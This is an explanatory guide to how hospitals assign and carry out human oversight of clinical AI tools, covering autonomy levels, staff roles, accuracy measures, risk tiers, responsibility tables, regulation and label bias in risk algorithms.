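# Human oversight of clinical AI: what clinicians, domain experts and governance leads each have to do

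## What human oversight of clinical AI is and who carries it out

Human oversight of clinical AI means approving, checking and correcting the AI software that hospitals and clinics use in patient care, and withdrawing it when necessary. A clinical AI tool is any software that uses a learned model to predict, interpret, draft or act in that care. The deployer is the hospital, practice or health system that puts a tool into use, and the developer is the company or research group that makes it. The deployer's staff do most of the oversight. Clinicians check individual outputs, specialists judge whether the tool makes clinical sense, and a governance lead, usually with a committee, is responsible for all the tools the organisation runs.

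### The tools and how common they are

Risk-prediction tools estimate the chance of an event from data in the electronic health record. A sepsis alert is a typical one. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment matters. The alert recalculates each inpatient's risk as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the risk crosses a threshold. Image-reading tools mark or classify findings on scans, tissue slides or endoscopy video.

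Drafting tools use large language models, which generate text, to write visit notes, chart summaries and replies to messages patients send through a clinic's portal. An alert can miss a sick patient or go off for a well one, whereas a draft can contain a fluent sentence about a medicine the patient never took.

An AI agent works toward a goal by planning, taking a step, looking at the result and revising the plan, until it completes the task, stops or hands the matter to a person. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) describe this cycle in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the US association of record-system vendors. They argue that checking whether the answer was correct was enough for a draft or a suggestion, but that somebody has to govern an agent's whole path of actions. Evidence on agents is still thin. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept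 systems and conceptual frameworks, and little prospective evaluation in routine care.

Prediction is the established use of AI in hospitals. In 2024, 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025). Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals using it forecast how inpatients' conditions would develop, a category that includes sepsis alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* uses the same data to show that 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Hospitals started using generative AI later. In 2024, 31.5% had it built into their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according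 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

Surveys from 2026 show further growth, though they measure different things. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a market research firm's survey of executives at 120 US health systems, 75% of which used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. That 59% is lower than the federal figure of 71% for predictive AI alone a year earlier, so the executives may have defined AI more narrowly, or the sample may differ.

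The best source on individual doctors is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 72% had at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The report's more prominent figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.) About 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, 19% to draft portal replies and 17% to assist diagnosis. By November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) was reporting a newer survey in which use had risen sharply again over the year, including for clinical decisions.

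### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Oversight is usually described by how a person is involved in the tool's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a one-page guide from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), ranks the three from most to least oversight.

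Other writers use these terms more loosely. In a systematic review, *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) found no standard terminology and recorded further variants, including humans "over", "under" and "along" the loop. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds "human in command", from European Union guidance of 2019, for the person with ultimate authority over a system. The same paper reserves "human on the loop" for low-risk systems, which does not match practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) examines automated insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes, where a wrong dose can do serious harm. The device adjusts insulin, and the user can suspend the automation at any moment and return to manual control. The supervisor is the patient, or a parent with no medical training.

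Being in the loop can also amount to very little. On November 24, 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that tries to say how much review is enough. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it, a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five things that do not count:

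- spot checks on a sample of outputs;
- a look at the output once the patient already has it;
- a bare confirmation that the software worked or that somebody filled in the paperwork;
- an output that takes effect by default when no clinician objects;
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge the case.

When an AI output goes ahead unless somebody objects, the arrangement is called human on the loop, and Utah's proposal for the 2027 session would not count it as review. The rule about overloaded clinicians goes further, because it disqualifies arrangements that look like human in the loop on paper. Sampling and later checks are still useful for monitoring, but they come too late for the patient concerned. The proposal may well change.

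Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, propose similar conditions from a clinical perspective. They consider oversight meaningful only if the clinician understands what the tool is for and how it fails, can look at the underlying clinical information, has the time and authority to reject the output, and can continue care safely when the system is down.

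### Five levels of autonomy

Terms such as "human in the loop" describe where the person is in the process but little about how much the tool may do. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* criticizes existing rules for not defining how oversight should grow with autonomy. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale for this purpose, from A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*.

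| Level | What the tool does | Who authorises the action | A tool that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | The tool proposes no action | A summary of a patient's chart |
| A1, advisory decision support | Gives advice that a person may carry out | The clinician, who also does the work | A sepsis alert that tells a nurse to assess a patient |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to run | The clinician, case by case | A drafted portal reply that waits for the doctor to send it |
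| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within limits | Nobody approves the single case; people set the limits beforehand | An insulin device that doses within settings chosen by the care team |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Nobody approves the single case | A hypothetical system that runs a patient's blood pressure treatment for months, changing drugs and doses |

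The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2 the tool begins to prepare actions that a computer can execute, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. A doctor who agrees with the advice at A1 must still write the order, whereas at A2 a click is enough, so careless approval takes less effort. At A3 a human no longer approves each case, and human in the loop becomes human on the loop at best. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing the order, which it treats as different degrees of agency. It calls for human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions and is sceptical of a nominal check at the end.

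A level applies to a task and its action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels at once. A sepsis alert that pages a nurse is at A1. If the hospital configures it to prepare orders for blood cultures and a lactate test, those orders are at A2, and if it places them without being asked, they are at A3. The level can therefore change even if the vendor has changed nothing. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* suggests a comparable way to sort an agent's actions into those it may perform automatically, such as spotting missing tests or organising past results, those that need a clinician's confirmation, and those it must escalate.

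On Liu and Liu's scale, A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a tool indefinitely. They also say that independent researchers have not yet tested whether different people would assign the same tool to the same level. This is an important gap because hospitals might write the scale into policy.

### Three roles and what each can see

The end user is the clinician or other staff member who uses the tool's output in patient care, and is the only one of the three who sees the patient. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can see that the patient has a fast pulse after walking back from physiotherapy, or that he has turned grey and confused since his blood pressure was last recorded. A doctor reading a note drafted by the tool was in the room and heard what the patient said. But neither the nurse nor the doctor can tell from one case whether the tool is usually right.

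A domain expert has specialist clinical knowledge and judges whether the tool's target, data and outputs are clinically right. For the sepsis alert, this might be an intensive care physician, who can tell whether the model predicts sepsis as doctors understand it or a convenient proxy from the billing data. For the drafting tool, it might be a cardiologist, who notices that a summary has changed "unstable angina" to "stable angina". A busy generalist could miss the dropped prefix, which changes how urgently the patient needs care.

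The AI governance lead is accountable for approving, recording, monitoring and withdrawing AI tools across the organisation. This person needs records to see what is happening across all cases and tools, for example that one ward gets ten times as many alerts as another, that three clinics have complained about the same drafting error, or that a vendor has changed its model. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform clinicians use to search and summarise patient records with reusable prompts. Scout's team gave each prompt an identifier and logged every use with its response, citations, cost and feedback. The team could then sample outputs, re-evaluate prompts after a model change and find users affected by a defect, but still could not assemble a complete series of incidents.

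The Scout team's experience also supports leaving clinical judgement to people close to the patient. The team concluded that frontline clinicians are best placed to write the prompts and assess their value and risk, and that central governance should secure and support the platform without prescribing local use. Where prompt writing was restricted, clinicians developed prompts in personal documents that the governance team could not see. This was one deployment of a search tool, so the lesson probably does not apply unchanged to an alert that interrupts every nurse in the building.

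One person may hold two roles. The intensive care physician who vets the sepsis alert may also receive it at night, and in a small hospital the chief medical officer may be both governance lead and domain expert. Combining roles requires fewer staff but removes a second person's review. Baydili and colleagues propose that the developer define the intended use, document the limits and validate updates. They object to leaving everything else to the clinician, who usually cannot inspect the training data or detect a slow decline in performance alone. The deployer should decide before adoption which of these people may block a launch or halt a running tool.

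### The basic measures

Suppose a sepsis alert runs on 1,000 inpatients, and specialists later read every chart and conclude that 50 of the patients had sepsis. Their conclusion is the reference standard, meaning the best available judgement of the truth, and the hospital scores the alert against it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
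| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert went off, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it did not go off, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alerts are false, even with fairly high sensitivity and specificity, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%.

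Calibration is the agreement between the risks a tool predicts and the rates at which events occur. Checking it requires the predicted percentages as well as the counts. If the 135 patients with an alert had an average predicted risk of 60%, about 81 of them would be expected to have sepsis. Only 40 did, so the tool would be overstating their risk roughly twofold. It could still rank patients well, but a doctor who trusted the displayed percentage would treat too readily.

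The nurses on this ward see the 135 alerts in the top row of the table, most of which are false. Their screens don't identify the 10 patients in the bottom row, whom the tool missed. Someone has to look for those patients, so checking sensitivity is a job for the domain expert and the governance lead.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It increases the danger to the missed patients. Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well a tool performs, so the table can go out of date even if the software stays the same. AMIA cautions that a human "check" is not enough for either problem, and asks for continuous monitoring of the tool and its users' behaviour.

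### Why a regulator's approval does not settle the matter

Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not show that an AI device has been tested for its effect on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for evidence on every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although their own breakdown classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted results. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. Most of the others had trials that used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as the main endpoint. Radiology accounts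 for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

The main reason is that most of these devices came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and needs no new prospective trial. An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, shows a similar pattern among 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of these, 668 took that pathway, six reported a randomised trial and 31 reported the demographics of the people studied.

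Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on public registries, so their counts will have missed developers' private studies and unregistered trials. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may be no better tested. The lack of a registered trial doesn't prove that a device fails, but the counts do show that a hospital can rarely look up whether a cleared device helps patients.

Even after good trials, that question can remain unanswered. Computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy has some of the strongest evidence in clinical AI. Baydili and colleagues report that in one trial across 12 English hospitals, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 48.4% to 56.6%. Yet in 2025 a US guideline panel could not recommend for or against routine use, because the evidence on long-term benefits, harms and costs was too uncertain.

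Models also tend to perform worse in new settings. In another of their examples, a model for detecting pancreatic cancer had an area under the curve (a summary of how well a model separates sick from well, where 1 is perfect) of 0.997 and 0.999 on two Taiwanese test sets. The figure was still high on American patients, at 0.920, but sensitivity for tumours under two centimetres, where doctors most need the help, fell from 92.1% to 63.1%.

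## Assigning responsibilities and authority before a tool is adopted

Regulatory clearance rarely shows whether a tool will help a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital has to judge that itself. It should decide who will do this before anyone signs a contract. The governance lead first lists the AI tools already in use, then sets up a standard form for proposing new tools and a way to sort them by risk. Each tool then needs a clinical owner, a technical owner and a written rule on who may approve, restrict or stop it.

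### The inventory

Many hospitals have an AI committee but no complete list of the AI tools they use. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the tools running in clinical areas. A spreadsheet updated by hand would not count towards the 10%, so the share with a usable list is probably higher. But lists kept by hand tend to miss tools that the hospital did not specifically choose to buy. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, has built AI into the workflow at thousands of hospitals, most of which never deliberately decided to buy it.

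To find the AI tools in use, the governance lead has to check features that record-system updates have switched on, software inside scanners and monitors, and departmental subscriptions, as well as purchasing records. Staff also need to be able to say, without fear of punishment, which public chatbots they use. Each entry in the inventory should give the tool's version, purpose, location, permitted actions, owners, risk tier and next review date, and explain how to switch it off.

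The list also needs a clear scope, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends that the governing group define explicitly which AI it governs. William Walders, chief digital and information officer of the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, told Healthcare Dive in June 2026 that a washing machine with AI in the hospital laundry can be left off because it makes no clinical decision, while a CT scanner probably belongs on the list. Scheduling software is harder to classify because it can affect care without making a clinical decision. If a model predicts which patients will miss appointments and the clinic double-books their slots, the ones who do turn up get shorter visits. It is safer to list such tools and review them lightly than to leave them off.

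### The proposal form

A proposal should describe the problem, what staff do about it now, what the tool produces, who will act on the output, and what happens when the system is down. If a proposal says "Nurses on the surgical wards screen for sepsis every 12 hours, and the alert should find patients who deteriorate in between", a reviewer can ask whether screening every four hours would work as well without AI. "Reduce deaths from sepsis" is too vague. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) puts this justification in a "Phase 0", before vendors are evaluated.

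*Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* offers a checklist for academic medical centres in which riskier projects must fill in more fields. Every project must name a champion, on the grounds that projects without a named owner fail regardless of technical quality. The paper also advises hospitals to require a model card before adopting a tool. A model card is a standard summary of a model's training data, its performance in different patient groups, its intended uses and its known limits. It is easier for a hospital to insist on a model card before it has committed to buying.

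In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry, suggest that the hospital also ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.

### Sorting by risk

The governance lead places a tool in a tier by asking how badly a wrong output could hurt a patient, how much the tool does without a person's approval, whether staff could undo the harm in time, and how many patients it affects.

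The number of dangerous errors that reach patients depends partly on how much a tool is used. Suppose one drafted portal reply in 2,000 contains a dangerous error that the doctor fails to notice. A practice that sends 40 drafted replies a week would send about one such error a year. A health system that sends 10,000 a week would send about five a week, even with the same software and equally careful doctors.

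It is better to set the tier by severity and reversibility, and let autonomy and patient numbers raise it but never lower it, than to average the four answers. A sepsis alert only advises, so it scores low on autonomy, but a missed case can be fatal and the delay in treatment can't be undone. Averaging would put the alert in the middle tier. The stricter rule puts more tools in the top tier and takes more of the committee's time, which is a reason to keep the review of low-risk tools very short.

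| Tier | Example | Review before use | Who approves | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A forecast of how many beds the hospital will need next week | Inventory entry, short form, privacy check | Department head, who tells the governance lead | Yearly |
| Medium | Drafted replies to questions about appointments and forms, which a member of staff must send | Full form, vendor's evidence, a trial in which staff check a sample of drafts | Governance lead and a domain expert | Quarterly |
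| High | A sepsis alert; drafted replies about medicines; any tool that changes treatment without approval case by case | Everything above, plus testing on local patients and with the clinicians who will use it | Full committee | Monthly at first |

The review intervals are starting points, and a hospital should shorten them when a tool is new or has recently changed. Drafted replies appear in two tiers because a tool's tier, like its level of autonomy, depends on how it is used.

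The Joint Commission and CHAI use a simpler test for how closely to monitor a tool, based on how near it is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. They would check tools that inform clinical decisions more often, and tools that only help with administration or documentation periodically. Periodic checks suit software that suggests billing codes, but they suit a note-drafting tool less well, because the next doctor may prescribe from a medicine list that the software got wrong.

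### Owners and the power to stop

The clinical owner is a clinician from the service that uses the tool, and is accountable for whether it continues to benefit patients. The technical owner is accountable for the data feeds, software versions, access rights and off switch. Both jobs continue after approval. In a sponsored article for hospital trustees, the American Hospital Association describes a system where each tool's business owner keeps reporting results to the AI committee, with a new evaluation every year and a review after major upgrades.

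Different people can hold the powers to approve, restrict and stop a tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans. The radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient. The radiology governance committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions, then inform the digital health team and report to the vendor.

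Several people should be able to stop a high-tier tool, but only the governance lead or the committee should be able to restart it. A needless stop usually does less harm than waiting a day for a meeting. But if nurses gave up manual sepsis screening when an automated alert was introduced, switching the alert off leaves patients with neither. The document that grants the power to stop a tool should therefore also specify what staff do instead and who tells them. The performance levels that should trigger a stop belong in the monitoring plan.

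### A responsibility table for the sepsis alert

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes a RACI matrix, a chart that shows who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. For clinical AI, the "accountable" column matters most, and it should hold one name per row. The version below, for a medium-sized hospital, replaces the "consulted" and "informed" columns with the accountable person's powers. A working copy would also name the person and a deputy beside each job title.

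| Check | Accountable | Who does the work | What the accountable person may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert predicts sepsis as the hospital's doctors define it | Intensive care physician (clinical owner) | Sepsis team and data analyst | Reject the tool |
| Vital signs and test results reach the model complete and on time | Clinical systems manager (technical owner) | Interface analysts | Switch the alert off while data are missing |
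| The alert is accurate on local patients, before launch and afterwards | Chief quality officer | Data analyst and chart reviewers | Block the launch or suspend the alert |
| Nurses can respond to the alert in their normal work | Chief nursing officer | Ward nurses and trainers | Delay the launch on any ward |
| Privacy, security and contract terms are acceptable | Privacy officer | Security and legal staff | Block the contract |
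| Someone assesses each patient who sets off an alert | Charge nurse on that shift | Bedside nurse | Call the rapid response team |
| The alert leads to earlier treatment at a tolerable workload | Intensive care physician (clinical owner) | Sepsis team | Restrict the alert to certain wards |
| Staff who report a missed or harmful case get an answer | Patient safety manager | Safety team | Suspend the alert during an investigation |
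| A vendor's update is safe to install | Clinical systems manager (technical owner) | Test team | Hold back the update |
| The hospital should keep using the alert at all | AI governance lead | Committee | Stop the alert everywhere |

The chief quality officer is accountable for accuracy, rather than the intensive care physician, who may well have proposed the tool and may want it to succeed. The name in the charge nurse's row changes every shift, so it comes from the rota. At night and at weekends, the administrator on call needs the governance lead's authority to stop the alert, and the technical staff on call need to know that they must stop it when the administrator tells them to.

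### How assignments fail

When two people own the same check, each can reasonably assume that the other has done it. If the quality department and the intensive care unit share the monthly accuracy review, it can lapse for half a year before anyone notices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* reports this risk, which emerged when its oversight template was filled in for an AI hiring system with two formally designated overseers. This was an exercise on paper in another field, but writing down the roles was enough to reveal the problem. The remedy is to assign the check to one person or split it into two different checks.

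A check can also have no owner. This happens when a tool arrives in a software update, or when the physician who championed it takes a job elsewhere. A hospital can guard against departures by linking the inventory to its staff records. When a named owner leaves, responsibility for the tool passes to the governance lead, who has a fixed period to find a new owner or switch the tool off.

An owner without the power to stop the tool is harder to spot, because the paperwork looks complete. The clinical owner may see that most alerts are false but have to wait for a quarterly meeting to get the tool stopped. Or the owner may have the authority on paper, but only the vendor can turn the alert off and its support desk is closed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the result as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. To expose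 the problem, the governance lead can run a rehearsal: phone the on-call staff one night, ask them to disable the alert in the test system, and time how long it takes.

### Central committee or departmental control

Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics, decided against a separate AI committee. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), its chief executive wrote accountability for AI into the charter of every existing board committee. Cross-functional teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects within their own domains, and aim to decide on each idea within 30 days.

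Departments know the clinical work and can move quickly. Tight central control also encourages people to bypass it, as some of Scout's users did. But departments can't see one another's tools. A nurse may receive sepsis, falls and deterioration alerts from three different departments, each of which found the number of its own alerts acceptable. Only someone who sees all three can work out the total. A department that wants a tool is also a poor judge of whether the evidence for it is good enough.

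The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends central coordination with local accountability, which seems the right division. The centre keeps the inventory, assigns each tool a tier, approves high-tier tools and can stop any of them. Departments approve low-tier tools, supply the clinical owners and decide how a tool fits their work. Published accounts are largely health systems' descriptions of their own arrangements, so the case for this division depends more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results.

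The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that the governing group include people from executive leadership, compliance, information technology, safety reporting, clinical practice, cybersecurity and privacy, and representatives of affected staff and patients. A group that large can set policy but is slow to review individual tools. Four or five members can handle most approvals and call in the others when needed. Whoever proposed a tool should present it but not vote on it.

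### What the main frameworks recommend

The American Medical Association (AMA) released an eight-step AI governance toolkit in 2025, written with the consultancy Manatt Health. The first step is to establish executive accountability, as Justice (2025) explains in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*. The remaining steps cover forming a working group, reviewing existing policies, developing new AI policies, project intake and vendor evaluation, updating implementation processes, monitoring, and staff readiness. The AMA's model has three tiers: executives who set priorities and delegate, advisory councils that review technologies, and frontline staff in each specialty who help develop and deploy them. The toolkit includes sample forms and model policies. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* lists the minimum contents of an AI policy,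 including permitted uses, prohibited uses such as entering patients' health information into public AI tools, rules on transparency and information retention, and training for everyone who uses AI.

In guidance from the same year, the Joint Commission and CHAI list governance as the first of seven elements. They recommend that a hospital designate at least one person with technology expertise, ideally in AI, to lead its use of these tools, and that it regularly update its governing board on AI use and outcomes. They do not ask for a standalone team. The governance element covers selection, risk management and oversight in general terms, and hospitals have to decide for themselves who may halt a tool.

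CHAI released more detailed governance playbooks on May 27, 2026, which more than 150 health AI leaders helped to develop, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). They cover eight areas, from organisational policy and structure to the management of outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it certifies hospitals and health systems and does not validate any AI product. A hospital can therefore be certified for its governance, safeguards, monitoring and training and still have a sepsis alert that may perform poorly.

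*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) noted that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation when it first appeared. US hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers. The certification is also voluntary, so a hospital can ignore the guidance and forgo certification without losing its accreditation. However, courts may consult such guidance when deciding what reasonable care required.

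*Keeping an Eye on AI* fills in what the other frameworks leave general, because its template describes the individual overseer. For each one, the hospital writes down:

- the knowledge and skills the person needs;
- the decisions the person may take, such as halting the system;
- the tasks the person must perform, with thresholds for a decision and the route for escalating a problem;
- the goals that guide the person's work.

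The template also has a place for the constraints on oversight, such as the time available. On most organisation charts, a senior radiologist with full authority would look like an adequate overseer even with no free time to do the work. The template's designers have applied it to four domains, two of them medical, to see whether people can use it. Those exercises could not show whether hospitals that use it catch more errors. A hospital could reasonably take its policy documents from the AMA, its organisational checklist from the Joint Commission and CHAI, and its job descriptions from this template.

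### Duties in law

The European Union's AI Act will make several of these recommendations compulsory, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. Hospitals that use high-risk AI devices will probably count mainly as deployers under the Act, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. The amended text of Article 26, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use, which requires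 someone at the hospital to be able to switch it off.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A sepsis alert sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Lawmakers considered removing medical devices from the Act's main high-risk regime but decided against it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

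A high-risk tool already in use before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, and this exemption may matter more than the dates. A private hospital that installs a sepsis alert in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 26 for it. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The amending regulation also allows the European Commission to relax some requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission could therefore relax the developer's duty to design for human oversight, but not the hospital's duty to assign it.

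Deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems, though they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A deployer can also become a provider, with much heavier obligations, by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving a general-purpose one a high-risk purpose. A department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to triage emergency patients could make its hospital a provider without realising it, which is another reason to keep an inventory.

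In England, the national standard DCB0160 requires health organisations that deploy health IT to have a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer makes sure that the organisation follows its clinical risk process, which includes keeping a hazard log and a written safety case. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on manufacturers. Both standards cover health software in general and predate the recent growth in AI. NHS England has had them under review, so hospitals should check the current versions. The clinical safety officer is well suited to several of the roles in the responsibility table, provided the hospital also gives them the power to suspend a tool.

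In the US, a 2024 federal rule against discrimination, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI as well as paper scoring charts. As published, it requires hospitals and practices that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Those duties took effect in May 2025. Other parts of the rule have faced legal challenges, so a hospital's lawyers should confirm the current text. A sepsis model that uses age as an input falls within the rule, so the inventory needs to list such inputs and the responsibility table needs to name the person who checks for them.

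### Hospitals without data scientists

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of these can do what the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. They report that even among hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested a model's accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to look for bias. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat this work. Hospitals rely on state licensing agencies instead of fully assessing every doctor themselves, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet models. The Biden administration supported the idea and the Trump administration opposes it, amid concern that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. Shared laboratories would spare small hospitals much technical work, but each hospital would still have to check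 that its own patients' lab results reach the model on time.

Walders told Healthcare Dive that the Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on the governing body but dropped the idea because one person in a small hospital may hold several jobs, such as a chief operating officer who also repairs the boiler and draws blood. A small hospital can put AI on the agenda of its existing quality committee and make one member the governance lead. For community health centres, the New York association CHCANYS lists the first steps as an inventory, a tiered policy on acceptable use and a named owner for that policy. Hospitals can adapt the Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) and its template, which also sorts uses by risk. In a Microsoft-sponsored guide for rural hospitals, the American Hospital Association (2026) advises starting with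 safety, privacy, risk tiers and clear expectations of vendors, and adding to these over time.

Outside parties can do some of the technical work. The Joint Commission and CHAI accept monitoring that relies on the vendor or on dashboards built into the record system, if the hospital arranges this when it negotiates the contract. A vendor that measures its own product has an interest in the result, so the hospital should ask for the underlying counts as well as the summary. A larger hospital nearby may lend a domain expert for a few hours a month, who also provides a second opinion. If nobody inside or outside the hospital can check a high-tier tool, the hospital should not adopt it yet.

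Checking for missed sepsis cases is easier in a small hospital. A 60-bed hospital might treat six patients for sepsis in a month, and a doctor and a nurse can read all six charts in an afternoon to see whether the alert went off. If it missed two, they can look into both cases in detail. They can't conclude much about the alert's sensitivity from six patients. To estimate that, they will need a year or more of charts, or figures pooled with other hospitals that run the same version.

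## Checking the clinical target and the quality of the data

Once a tool has named owners, the domain expert first checks whether the model predicts the outcome that matters for patients' care. A model can accurately predict its label, the recorded outcome it was trained to predict, and still select the wrong patients. Developers usually choose a label that a hospital or insurer already stores, such as a bill, a diagnosis code or an antibiotic order, because records have no field for whether a patient needed help and didn't get it.

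### When cost stands in for illness

The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

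Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same algorithm score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores they had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was total medical cost in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and testing the algorithm only against its cost label would not have revealed the problem.

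The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
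| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those above the threshold, and made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. A more widely quoted increase in that share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, and no trained model achieved it. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

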